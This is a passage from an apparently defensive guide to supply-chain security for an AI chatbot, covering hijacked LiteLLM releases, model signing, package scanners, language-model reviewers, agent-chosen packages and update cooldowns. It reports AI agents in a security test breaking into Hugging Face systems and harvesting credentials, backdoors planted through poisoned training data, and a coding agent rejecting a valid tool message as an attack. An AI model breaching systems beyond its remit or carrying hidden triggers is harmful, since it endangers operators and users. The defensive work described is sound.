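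Version 1.2 of SLSA, published in late 2025, added separate levels for the source code and how developers approve it, which the build levels do not cover. The lowest source level requires keeping the code in a version control system, and the highest requires that two people review each change.

### Testing the checks on LiteLLM

After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to add SLSA provenance so that users could verify that a release came from the project and nobody had changed it since. The malicious version 1.107.0 would have passed both checks, because it came from LiteLLM's pipeline and nobody needed to change it after publication. Cornelißen notes that its signature and origin therefore looked correct.

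An ordinary PyPI attestation would have recorded the repository whose workflow published the package. For LiteLLM, this was the genuine release repository, which was private. The attacker had altered the workflow to fetch its source from a lookalike repository, but this type of attestation has no field for a second repository. The attestation would also have recorded the release repository's commit, where the attacker's change was visible, but outsiders could not have inspected it because the repository was private.

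Full SLSA provenance can list every source that a build used, but the specification doesn't guarantee a complete list, even at Level 3. A company should therefore treat a missing source as a failure.

The container image came with a record of its source. Help Net Security reports that the record named Berri-AI/litellm, while the genuine project is BerriAI/litellm. A company rule to accept only images built from exactly BerriAI/litellm would have rejected this one. A program should make the comparison, because an engineer could easily miss the hyphen. The company should run that program on its own systems, since an attacker who can rewrite the publisher's pipeline can remove any check inside it.

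Comparing the package with the public source would also have worked. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (박정환, 2026) explains that the official source for version 1.107.0 was clean. The published packages contained three extra files, cook.pth, cook.py and sitecustomize.py, which the attacker had included by adding one line to the build settings. Comparing a list of the files in the package with a list of those the official source should produce would have been enough to find them, without an exact rebuild.

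| Check | Harmful versions in March | Harmful version in October |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file with the hash of an earlier version | Keeps them out | Keeps it out |
| Attestation from the usual pipeline | Missing | Would have been valid |
| Matching release tag in the public repository | Missing | Present |
| Package contents match the public source | No | No |
| Source recorded for the container image | No harmful image | Wrong by one hyphen |

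Boost Security found that the March versions had no release tags on GitHub and had bypassed the normal pipeline. Trusted publishing would therefore have made them stand out, but LiteLLM adopted it only afterwards. The October attacker avoided both warning signs, so only the checks on the source could have identified the new version as harmful. The same may be true of the harmful agent-framework versions, which were published under Microsoft's genuine identity.

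LiteLLM's review rules worked at first. Jensen and Wang (2026) report in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the attacker first tried to change the release repository through the normal approval process but could not get approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the rules. Automatically halting all releases whenever anyone relaxed those rules might have helped, if the halt ran somewhere that GitHub owners could not control.

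The rule that two engineers must start and approve a release failed because an approval identifies an account rather than the person using it, and a stolen token is enough to act as that account. Jensen and Wang add that GitHub does not require a second login factor when someone uses the type of token stolen here, even for sensitive changes.

According to IT-Administrator, the attacker also used another account to delete the workflow records. One advantage of a public signature log is that project owners cannot delete its entries. The log would have preserved evidence of which workflow signed what, although it would not have stopped the release.

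LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and switched in November to keyless signing, which uses short-lived certificates like those described above. This leaves no permanent signing key to steal, though the October attacker didn't need to steal one. Replacing the key doesn't cancel old signatures, so the malicious image's signature is presumably still valid for anyone who trusts the old key. Those users need to remove that key or accept it only for digests they already know to be good.

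### Why a name is not an identity

The October attacker used two lookalike names that were available to anyone. One was the repository name with the extra hyphen, and the other was litellm.dev, the site where the malware sent stolen data. The project's real site is litellm.ai. According to 박정환's summary, somebody registered litellm.dev on 13 October.

Even a correctly spelled name can return a different model from one day to the next, because a program that specifies only the name gets the current files on the repository's main branch, the default version.

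The account may also change hands. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner could then create a model with the same name as one of the old account's models, and programs that still requested the old model by name would download the new one.

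A transfer of ownership creates a similar problem. When an organisation moves a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the old account is later deleted and somebody else registers the account name, they can upload their own model under the old name, and it takes precedence over the redirect. Until then, users may not notice anything wrong, because the redirect keeps their programs working.

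Unit 42 tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services whose catalogues included models from Hugging Face. The researchers registered abandoned names still in the catalogues and uploaded models containing code that connected back to the researchers. When they deployed these models through the cloud services, they gained access to the machines running the models. Google began daily checks for abandoned names after Unit 42 reported the problem. The researchers also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to models by names open to this attack.

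PyPI's trusted publishing stores the numeric identifier of the GitHub account as well as its name. Someone who registers an abandoned account name gets a new identifier, so PyPI refuses the upload.

For a model, the remedy is to pin a commit hash. In the transformers library, a developer adds the `revision` setting:

`from_pretrained("account/model", revision="full 40-character commit hash")`

The commit hash depends on every file in that version of the repository. For large weights files, the repository stores a short record containing the file's SHA-256 hash, so changing the weights would change this record and therefore the commit hash. If a stranger takes over the account name and creates a new repository, the requested commit won't exist there. The download will fail, which may stop the chatbot from working but will prevent it from loading the stranger's model.

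In transformers, the `revision` setting does not pin Python code that a model loads from another repository, so developers need to set `code_revision` as well or avoid such models. A pinned version will also disappear if its publisher deletes it, so a company that depends on a model should keep its own copy.

### Verifying a model's signature

A commit hash identifies a version but does not show who made it. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification adds evidence of who did. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped develop it, and version 1.0 of the software appeared in April 2025.

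To sign a model, the publisher's tool calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, then signs it. The publisher can sign with a Sigstore identity, an ordinary key or a certificate from the organisation's own authority. The signature is a small file that accompanies the model.

A company downloads the folder and the signature file and tells the verification tool which publisher to expect. The tool checks that this publisher signed the manifest, then recalculates every hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. By default, it rejects the model if any file has changed, is missing or is not listed in the manifest. This last check would catch a harmful Python file added beside safe weights. Someone who converts the model to GGUF has to sign the new file themselves, since the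 original signature no longer matches.

NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Hugging Face does not require signatures, so a company that accepted only signed models could not use most of the models there. For unsigned models, the company can record the hashes when it first approves a version. The hashes let it detect later changes but can't show whether the first copy was genuine.

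### Whether the hub altered the model

Hashes fetched from a hub help verify an update only if the hub itself has not been compromised. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. The agents, which turned out to be OpenAI's and from a cybersecurity test, used a malicious dataset to run code on a processing server, collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

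Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or demonstration apps. It describes the company's container images and published packages as "verified clean". The statement about models is weaker, since it means only that investigators found no sign of changes. The disclosure doesn't explain how they checked, or whether they compared the weights with copies the intruders could not have reached.

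Hugging Face later reported no unauthorised commits, workflow changes, images or packages in its software supply chain, according to Dubach's summary in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Dubach cautions that this does not mean the intruders were unable to make such changes.

Hugging Face is probably right that nobody altered its models. Popular models have so many copies elsewhere that a changed file would probably cause a mismatch somewhere. Rarely used models have less of this protection. If the chatbot's operators had recorded their models' hashes before July, they could download the models again and compare the hashes themselves. Anyone who first downloaded an unsigned model afterwards has to rely largely on Hugging Face's investigation. A publisher's signature would remove most of that dependence, because an intruder at the hub would not have the publisher's key.

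### Why rebuilding a model is seldom possible

None of this shows how the publisher produced the weights. Users can check a software package by rebuilding it from its source. To check a language model in the same way, they would have to retrain it on the same data, but most publishers do not release all their data, and few users could afford the computing time.

Repeating a training run would usually give different weights. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of the calculations matters. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split large sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. The differences grow over many training steps, so a mismatch between the hashes of the final weights would not prove that anybody had cheated.

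Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found a way for an auditor to repeat a training run on a different type of graphics processor and obtain identical weights. The trainer calculates at higher precision than needed, rounds the results at fixed points and records certain rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. They demonstrated the method on an image model and on GPT-2, which has a little over 100 million parameters. The auditor must still repeat the whole training run, or enough of it to find any disagreement.

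Training records can allow partial checks. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that trainers save the weights at intervals and record which data they used in between. A verifier then repeats the training for some of these intervals and checks that each result is close to the next saved weights. The match need only be close, and Zhang and colleagues (2022) exploited this tolerance to forge convincing records with less work than honest training takes.

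Cryptography could in principle remove the need to repeat any of the training. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built a system that lets a trainer prove, without revealing the data, that they followed the stated procedure. Checking a proof takes a fraction of a second, but producing one took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and the chatbot's language model may have several hundred times as many parameters.

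A few publishers release enough for outsiders to examine the training. For each of its Pythia models, the research group EleutherAI published 154 sets of intermediate weights and the means to reconstruct the exact order of the training data. These records let researchers repeat part of a run or search the data for a suspicious phrase. Even perfect proof that a model was trained on the stated data would not rule out a backdoor, because that data could itself be poisoned. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor.

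The last steps of producing a model are much easier to repeat. Converting published weights to GGUF needs no training data and usually takes minutes or hours on one machine. The company could therefore verify the original publisher's weights and make the compressed copy itself, instead of trusting one made by a stranger. It would still have to test the result, because a dishonest publisher could have prepared weights that become harmful when compressed.

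## Checking what a code update does, and limiting the damage if it is bad

A valid signature shows who published a new version of the company's gateway library, but the company still has to check what the new code does. Suppose version 4.2.1 replaces 4.2.0, and an engineer downloads the package without installing it and confirms its origin. Before the new version reaches all the chatbot's users, she can compare the package with its source code, read and scan the changes, run it in isolation and release it to a few users. Each of these steps misses some attacks, so the company also needs to limit what a bad version could steal.

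### Comparing and reading the new version

The engineer unpacks the file and runs a short script that lists anything missing from the public source. This takes minutes and would have exposed both LiteLLM attacks, but it cannot reveal malicious code that is also in the public source. It works less well for compiled code, which she would have to rebuild before comparing it.

Next she compares 4.2.1 with 4.2.0, looking first for new dependencies and for code that runs without the gateway calling it. A new dependency may bring in several packages that nobody at the company has examined. In Python, she looks for start-up files like those in the LiteLLM attacks. Packages in source form can also run a build script during installation, but she can tell pip to accept only ready-built packages.

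npm packages can declare install scripts, which npm runs automatically with all the user's permissions. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, cite an estimate that only 2.2% of packages declare one. Of the malicious versions they collected, 81.6% did. An update that adds an install script for the first time therefore deserves a close look, although some packages need one to set up compiled parts.

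She then reads the remaining changes, which are usually much shorter than the package. *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, by Wyss, Tassio and colleagues, found that a plain comparison of two consecutive versions was on average 78.8% smaller than the full package. In their three-month trial on popular packages, 71.7% of updates changed no code or scripts. A small fix to the gateway might take half an hour to read, but a major release could take days.

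A reader who knows what the package is for can notice things a scanner would miss. The line that made postmark-mcp send a copy of every email to the package's author would have been obvious to anyone who read that update. But reviewers get tired, and few would have opened the compressed test files that hid part of the XZ backdoor.

### What package scanners catch

Scanning is much quicker. Guo and colleagues ran 11 tools on 6,420 malicious versions of npm packages and 7,288 popular benign packages. Six of their results show how widely the tools differ. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published figures.

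| Scanner | Method | Malicious packages caught | Benign packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | Flags any sensitive function | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| Packj, with an isolated run | Also records what the package does | 95.5% | 63.9% |
| GuardDog | Follows data from sensitive sources to the network | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | Requires several kinds of evidence together | 46.1% | 0.1% |
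| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| SocketAI | A language model judges the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |

The tools differ mainly because malicious and benign packages use the same functions. Packj warns about what code could do, so it flags most packages. GENIE looks for strong evidence of bad intent and misses more than half of the malware. A gateway is hard for any scanner to classify because it normally reads secret keys and sends data to outside servers.

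GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package. If each of the chatbot's hundred packages were updated once a month, GuardDog would raise two or three false alarms a month, which one person could investigate. Packj without the isolated run would raise about 85, and people would soon stop reading them.

The detection rates probably overstate how well the scanners would catch a hijacked gateway. About 80% of the malicious packages made no attempt to evade detection, and many came from campaigns that reuse the same code under different names. GuardDog caught only 7% of the packages that construct code while running and then execute it. The experts who labelled the malware used GuardDog and another scanner to find suspicious lines, so they may have discarded malware that both tools missed.

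Scanners also go out of date. One machine-learning tool detected 87% of malware from 2021 but only 39% of malware from 2023, because attackers had started writing shorter, simpler code that looked more like ordinary packages.

Trials on real uploads show how much work a scanner creates, but they cannot measure how much malware it misses. *MalGuard* (2025) examined 64,348 packages that its researchers collected from PyPI over about five weeks and flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious. Most of the other 31 were harmless demonstrations that people had uploaded as tests. In a trial at a multinational software company, *One Detector Fits All* (2025) monitored 1,596 packages for 37 days. It raised an average of 1.24 false alarms a day, which a security team can check in a few minutes, even though the researchers had set the tool to accept a high false-alarm rate.

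### Language models as reviewers

A language model can also read the changes. Wyss and colleagues removed repeated code from each comparison of two versions and asked models whether the remaining code was malicious. The best model, GPT-4o, flagged all 209 malicious samples and only eight of 2,000 typical updates. However, only 46 of the malicious samples were real hijacked updates, and the other 163 were copies of well-known packages with malware added.

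During the live trial, GPT-4o reviewed 7,661 updates and flagged seven. Three were false alarms, and the other four came from a video downloader whose author had disguised all its code, though the researchers found nothing clearly malicious in it. A review typically took 12 seconds. With the more expensive GPT-4-Turbo, reviewing an update cost an average of $0.25, compared with $5.46 for reading a whole package.

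Other tests show that the results depend heavily on how a tool uses the model. IntelGuard and SocketAI both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, yet IntelGuard caught more than twice as much malware. IntelGuard gave the model examples of known malware similar to the code being checked, while SocketAI had the model challenge its own findings, which often led it to withdraw correct ones.

Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested 13 models with five styles of instruction and up to three settings for randomness. In 51% of these combinations, more than half of the model's warnings were false. One Qwen model identified every file correctly at one randomness setting and caught no malware at another. The test used only ten malicious files and 93 benign ones, so the scores are rough. Ryan and colleagues recommend using models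 to choose packages for people to examine, which seems right.

A model might also do well because it saw the same malware in training. *MalTotal* (2026) tested for this by comparing accuracy on packages released before and after the training cutoff, and found it only marginally better on the older ones.

Datadog, a monitoring company, uses a cheap model to screen every change and a stronger one to investigate anything suspicious. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, report that the stronger model cut false alarms on 690 code changes from 17 to none. The system caught 95.5% of the malicious packages in Datadog's collection, at an estimated cost of $0.025 for a package of median size. These are the company's own figures, and the false-alarm and detection results come from different sets of code.

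At such prices, the company can have a model review every update to its hundred packages. But a determined attacker can still get past the review. Wyss and colleagues lightly disguised two known attacks, and two of their three models missed them. The third, GPT-4o, missed them when several disguises were combined. Newer models may do better, but an attacker can test malware on them before publishing it. Combining several tools helped only slightly in Guo and colleagues' study, where the best combination was right 97.2% of the time, compared with 96.3% for IntelGuard alone.

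### Running it with false credentials

The engineer now installs 4.2.1 on an isolated machine whose provider keys, cloud login and documents are all fake. Monitoring software records every file the gateway opens, every program it starts and every address it tries to contact. She starts Python, then the gateway, and sends it a few dozen questions, with a dummy server in place of the real providers. Then she does the same with 4.2.0 and compares the records. Both versions should read the provider keys, but only a bad one should open the cloud login or try to contact an unfamiliar address.

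This check would very likely have caught the malware in LiteLLM and agent-framework, which searched for credentials as soon as Python started. It may take several days to set up and then a few minutes per update. Packj's isolated runs took 18 seconds each, but Packj flagged nearly two thirds of benign packages because it applies the same fixed rules to every package. Comparing each package with its own previous version should produce fewer false alarms, though Guo and colleagues did not test this.

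Running an update in isolation shows only what it does during that run. Malware can wait for a certain date or check whether it is on a test machine, and Guo and colleagues found such checks among the hardest tricks to detect. The XZ backdoor would have stayed inactive because nobody running the test had the attacker's key. The engineer should also use the functions the company relies on, because a test of postmark-mcp that never sent an email would have missed the extra recipient.

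### Releasing it gradually and going back

If the run looks normal, she sends 5% of the chatbot's questions to a server with the new version and leaves the rest on the old one. Crashes, slow answers and rejected requests usually appear within hours, but rare faults take longer. With 1,000 questions a day, the new version gets 50, so a fault that affects one question in 1,000 has only a 30% chance of appearing in the first week. The company also pays for a second server and for someone to watch the results.

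A gradual release does little to limit theft, because a password stealer on just one server can copy the provider keys. The trial server should therefore have its own keys, with low spending limits.

The engineer also keeps the old version ready as a complete container image, pinned by its digest, along with its settings. A rollback then takes minutes and doesn't depend on the registry. She should practise it, because a new version may change the database in a way the old one cannot read, and she would then also need a copy of the database from before the update. Returning to 4.2.0 stops a malfunction but doesn't recover stolen secrets. It also brings back any vulnerability that 4.2.1 fixed.

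### Deciding which parts to check most carefully

The company can do all this for its gateway but not for every dependency. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that the average npm package relies on 79 others. In a collection of 9,127 benign Python packages that Ryan and colleagues examined, the median length was 288 lines of code and the mean was 134,148. AI systems depend on several very long packages for numerical computing. At 300 lines an hour, one person would take about two and a half weeks to read a hundred packages of median length and more than 20 years to read a hundred of mean length. Most of the longer packages would have new versions long before the reader finished.

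It makes sense to rank components by the secrets and customer data they can access and the actions they can take, such as sending email or spending money.

| Component | What it can reach | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Build tools, including scanners | Publishing keys and everything that goes into production | All of the steps above |
| Gateway | Provider keys, every question and answer, and the company's money | All of the steps above |
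| Agent framework | Internal documents and every tool the chatbot can use | All, with most reading time spent on the code that controls tools |
| PDF reader | The documents, including files from strangers | Scan, isolated run and fast security fixes |
| Inference library on a separate server | Questions and answers, but no provider keys | Scan, isolated run and gradual release |

A package normally has the same access as the program that loads it. Even a tiny date-formatting package inside the gateway can read all the provider keys, so it belongs in the same row as the gateway. A package's size and download count are poor indicators of its access.

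The company can lower a component's rank by isolating it from the others. If the PDF reader runs in its own container, with no keys and no internet connection, a malicious release can still misread documents but can steal much less. Setting this up takes some work once, and it makes every later update less risky.

### Limiting what a bad version can steal

**Credentials.** Each part of the chatbot should have its own credentials, with only the permissions it needs. The gateway's OpenAI key should have a monthly spending limit and should not be able to create other keys. Credentials that expire within minutes are safer, because most will be useless by the time a thief tries them. They protect less while the malware is still running, because it may be able to request new ones, as the agent-framework malware tried to do.

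**Outbound connections.** The gateway needs to contact a few model providers and some internal servers. A firewall can block all other addresses, which would have stopped the October malware from sending stolen data to litellm.dev. Somebody has to maintain the list of allowed addresses, because the chatbot will stop working if a provider changes its address and the list isn't updated. The firewall also wouldn't stop malware that sends data through a permitted service, as postmark-mcp did with the email service it was supposed to use.

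**Separate environments.** The machine that installs and tests packages should have no production keys. A separate step that runs no outside code can then deploy the finished image to the server. This adds a little time to each build and makes faults harder to investigate, because developers can't simply log in and look around.

### Replacing every exposed secret

These measures reduce how much can be stolen, but the company should still prepare for a theft. For each machine, it needs a list of every secret that software there could read, who can replace each one, and which systems will stop working until it is replaced. Without the list, the team will probably replace the provider keys but forget something like a database password in an old settings file.

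If 4.2.1 turned out to be malicious, the company should first cut the affected machines off from the network and save their logs. It should then revoke the exposed secrets and issue new ones from a machine that never had the bad version. The malware can steal the new secrets too if someone puts them on an infected server. The company should also rebuild the servers from a known good image, because the malware may have installed something else that deleting the package would not remove.

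The team should also try every old secret to confirm that it no longer works. In May, LiteLLM would have learned from such a test that its exposed master key still worked. The team may also be able to tell from the cloud and model providers' logs whether anyone used the stolen keys before the company revoked them. Rehearsing these steps once a year would take perhaps a day and would reveal secrets that nobody knows how to replace.

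### When a coding agent chooses the package

Developers increasingly ask coding agents to add features, and the agents choose which packages and versions to install. They often pick an old version that appeared in their training data, and that version may have vulnerabilities that the maintainers have since fixed.

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) measures how often this happens and presents a tool of the same name to prevent it. The tool uses a hook, a program that runs at fixed points in the agent's work and can block an action. When the agent tries to record a dependency, YUL looks up the newest version in the registry. If the agent's choice excludes that version, or if the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and shows the agent what to correct.

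The researchers wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems (each a programming language's registry and tools, or a similar system). Each task asked for a feature without naming a package. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each did every task three times with YUL and three times without it, for a total of 720 runs.

Without YUL, Opus chose an outdated version in 42 of the 146 runs in which it added the expected package (29%), and DeepSeek did so in 54 of 139 (39%). With YUL, Opus ended on the newest version in 39 of 42 runs that began with an outdated choice (93%), and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54 (96%). In both of DeepSeek's failures, it rejected YUL's message as a possible attack because it did not recognise the suggested versions.

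The rates differed greatly between ecosystems. Both agents chose outdated versions in all 30 of their runs with GitHub Actions, the ready-made steps for build pipelines, and in none of their runs with PyPI or npm, where they mostly used commands that look up the newest version. Without GitHub Actions, the overall rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. A company with a Python chatbot therefore has more reason to worry about the pipeline files its agents write than about the Python packages they choose.

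YUL's rule also has a serious weakness, because the newest version is sometimes malicious. While the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI in October, YUL would have rejected a pin to the previous, safe version and directed the agent to use 1.107.0. Sharma and colleagues treat delaying updates as a risk because it leaves known vulnerabilities in place. The company could keep the hook but have it accept only versions the company has already checked.

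Other tools act when the agent runs an install command. Sharma and colleagues mention Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, which block packages listed in a malware database, but a new attack will not be listed for its first minutes or hours. They also describe a hook by Bagmar and Saraf that rejects misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known-vulnerable packages. It stopped 10 of 11 test attacks.

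### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the invented names and register malicious packages under them. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). Coding agents make it more dangerous because they can install such a package without a developer reading its name first, and *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that the attacker's code may then run in the agent's own environment.

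In the most recent study, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each in April, then checked the package names in their answers against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist when they answered. This is close to the 2024 average of 5.2% for commercial models in an earlier study. Open models averaged 21.7% in that study, but the rate for the one open model Churilov tested was 4.8%.

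All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several providers. Few people seem to have tried. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were in use about six months later, and only one is known to have carried malware. The 104 shared names had been public by accident for most of that time. This made no detectable difference, but the comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect. More worryingly, the models recommended at least 23 names that had previously belonged to malware.

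Churilov did not test agents that can search a registry, so these figures may not apply to them. Smaller models that run on a developer's own computer may do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) collected 823 package names from such models and flagged 179, or 21.7%. Half of the flagged names did not exist. The others existed but had suspicious descriptions or histories, and some were lookalikes of well-known packages. "skimage", for example, is not the package name of the image library scikit-image.

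A check that a package exists, like YUL's, stops an invented name only until somebody registers it. The company would be safer if its agents could install packages only from an internal copy of the registry, limited to approved versions. A person would have to approve anything else, and could first check the package's age, publisher and source. Developers would sometimes have to wait for approval, so the company would need someone who can respond quickly.

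## When to install: waiting against patching at once

Even when the company can check a new version, it has to decide how soon to install it. A cooldown is a rule that nobody installs a release until it has been public for a set time, often a week. If the release is malicious, somebody may discover this before the company installs it. But if the release fixes a vulnerability, the company stays exposed until the cooldown ends.

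### The case for waiting a week

William Woodruff, a software security engineer, argued for cooldowns in a blog post in November 2025 and again in December. Attackers may control a project for weeks or months before using it, but once they publish a harmful version, somebody usually finds it within hours or days. Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week, a result that *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) quotes and disputes. By Woodruff's count, a seven-day cooldown would have protected users from those eight, and a 14-day cooldown from nine.

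Later attacks mostly fit the pattern. In March 2026 attackers hijacked axios, an npm package for making web requests that has over 100 million downloads a week. Researchers discovered the malicious versions after about three hours, according to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026). The harmful LiteLLM and agent-framework releases on PyPI each lasted less than three hours. A seven-day cooldown might have narrowly failed against postmark-mcp, which lasted about a week, and it would have failed against XZ.

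A malicious release can do serious damage within a few hours. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of build tools. These stayed on npm for four to five hours, and Schneider reports in *Dependency cooldowns* that thousands of developers lost keys and tokens in that time. Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

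Ten attacks is a small sample, and it includes only attacks that somebody noticed. insanitybit adds that they happened when few people used cooldowns, so they can't show what attackers would do if most people waited. Readers made the same point to Woodruff, who posts as yossarian, in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, an online discussion of his article. Someone replied that stopping even four attacks in ten would be worthwhile, because waiting has almost no downside. Stopping that many does seem worthwhile, but waiting can do great harm when the release contains an urgent fix.

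### How installers and update bots apply the rule

With a cooldown, an installer ignores every version that is too new and takes the newest one left. Willison (2026), in *5 posts tagged “dependency-cooldowns”*, tried this with his own package, LLM, three days after he had released version 0.31:

`pip install llm --uploaded-prior-to P4D`

P4D means a period of four days, so pip skipped version 0.31 and installed 0.30. When this option was introduced in January 2026, it accepted only a fixed date, which is useful for recreating an old installation. A cooldown needs a limit that moves forward each day, which pip has supported since April.

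Most of the popular installers for Python and JavaScript added a cooldown setting between September 2025 and spring 2026, according to a survey by the software developer Andrew Nesbitt. He counted at least fourteen names for it. The tools differ in whether it covers transitive dependencies, which matters to a company that has LiteLLM only because its agent framework requires it.

A cooldown is still necessary with a lock file, because somebody has to refresh the file eventually, and without a cooldown the refresh may pick up a version that is ten minutes old.

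Many teams use a bot to handle updates. GitHub's Dependabot looks for new versions and proposes each one as a change for the developers to approve. Since July 2026 it has waited three days by default before proposing a routine update, a delay known as a cooldown. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026, which found that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. It also says that three days avoids holding updates back longer than necessary.

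The bot's cooldown applies only to updates that go through the bot. A developer who types an install command can still get a release that came out a minute ago, so the company should also set a cooldown in the installer on every machine.

The age of a version can also mislead. For the ready-made pipeline steps in GitHub Actions, Dependabot counts a version's age from the date of the underlying commit. Nesbitt points out that a release published today from a 100-day-old commit therefore passes a seven-day rule at once. A cooldown on new versions would not have stopped the attack on Trivy either, because the attackers moved existing version tags to malicious code. Pipelines need to pin such steps by commit hash.

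### Who has adopted cooldowns

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) measured how many well-known projects had turned on Dependabot's cooldown while it was still optional. The study started with the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories (stars are users' bookmarks). Excluding copies and archived projects left 9,165, of which 7,636 had no Dependabot settings file. Further exclusions left 1,462 active repositories, whose settings the study tracked from July 2025 to the end of April 2026.

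Only 135 of these, or 9.2%, adopted a cooldown. Adoption grew most in March and April 2026, perhaps partly because of the axios attack. None of the 135 gave it up completely. In a few cases, developers removed the cooldown from part of a project, usually because Dependabot did not yet support cooldowns there and had stopped working.

Two researchers independently read the commit messages and discussions to find out why each project adopted the cooldown. They identified a motive in 92 cases, and security was at least part of it in 83. In 43 cases, the developers were responding to a warning from an automated checker such as zizmor, which inspects pipeline settings.

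The projects kept their settings simple. The researchers found 244 settings with a general delay (a project can have separate settings for each registry it uses). Of these, 157 (64.3%) used seven days. Fewer than one in ten set different delays for large and small updates. Nesbitt notes that zizmor, a tool Woodruff develops, warns by default about any delay shorter than seven days. Seven days may therefore be popular more because of one tool's default than because many developers chose it independently.

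The study did not measure whether cooldowns protected anyone, and Tanaka and colleagues say it doesn't show that seven days is the best choice. The adoption figure is also out of date, because GitHub's new default applies to every project that uses Dependabot for routine updates, unless its developers opt out. The 7,636 repositories without a settings file may use another bot or update by hand.

### Who finds the malware while others wait

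If everybody waits a week to install a new release, there may be nobody left to discover an attack hidden in it. Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that these cooldowns work only because other people don't use them. Those people install the release at once and get hacked, and everyone who waited learns of the attack from them. He considers this unfair and unsustainable.

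Supporters reply that security companies, not victims, find most of the malware. These companies scan new uploads automatically, and being the first to report an attack brings them customers. A cooldown gives them time to find the malware, and if they do, nobody has to install it for others to learn about it.

The attacks on AI packages support both sides. Security firms found LiteLLM's October release and both harmful versions of agent-framework, but users discovered the March attack on LiteLLM and the XZ backdoor. In the case of axios, StepSecurity says that its scanner flagged the release and that its monitoring software, which it also sells, detected the malware contacting the attacker from a real project's pipeline, which had already installed the release.

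Scanners seem good at finding the crude password stealers that most hijackers use. Google Threat Intelligence Group also finds that malicious open-source packages tend to be discovered much sooner than other kinds of supply-chain attack. Paterson's objection is stronger for subtle attacks, which a scanner may miss until somebody uses the package in real work. If everyone waited, those attacks would probably go undetected for longer.

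The company can run each new gateway release in isolation with fake credentials on the day it appears, report anything suspicious, and still wait a week before using it in production. That way, it does not rely entirely on other users being harmed to learn that a release is unsafe.

Paterson would prefer the registry to delay new releases. In his proposal, a new release would enter an upload queue, where scanners and volunteers could examine it for several days before the public could install it. The registry would also notify the project's maintainers, who would know at once if they had not made the release. Debian, a Linux system, similarly keeps new package versions in its "unstable" edition, normally for two to ten days, before moving them to "testing".

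A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, and nobody could bypass it by accident. But it would delay security fixes for everyone unless the registry had staff to approve exceptions. Paterson suggests charging companies for a faster review. PyPI and npm still make releases available immediately. A company that wants a queue now can run an internal copy of the registry that accepts only releases at least a week old. This also covers developers who install packages by hand.

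### Attackers who outlast the delay

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that even a 30-day-old package may be unsafe, and that a cooldown delays a maintainer's urgent fix just as it delays an attacker's malware. Sonatype sells an alternative, a service that rates each release and quarantines suspicious ones.

The argument is sound, but it is a weaker objection to cooldowns than the title suggests. GitHub also describes the delay as one layer of defence among several, and Sonatype accepts that a short delay can be useful. Sonatype's own approach relies on automated judgements, which can be wrong. Cooldowns and automated checks work better together, because waiting gives the people who maintain scanners time to recognise a new attack.

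An attacker could write malware that does nothing for the first two weeks. Datadog expects more malware like this as cooldowns spread. Scanners can respond by running the package with the clock set forward, but the malware can check the date with an outside server, as a participant in yossarian's discussion points out.

But even if the malicious code stays dormant, attackers who publish with stolen credentials may be caught when the genuine maintainers notice a version they did not make. Most hijackers therefore cannot count on going unnoticed for two weeks. Delaying the attack works better for attackers who are the rightful publishers, like those behind XZ and postmark-mcp, because nobody is surprised when they publish a new version. A cooldown offers little protection against them, and probably little against backdoored models, since a backdoor in the weights may leave no sign until somebody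 uses the trigger.

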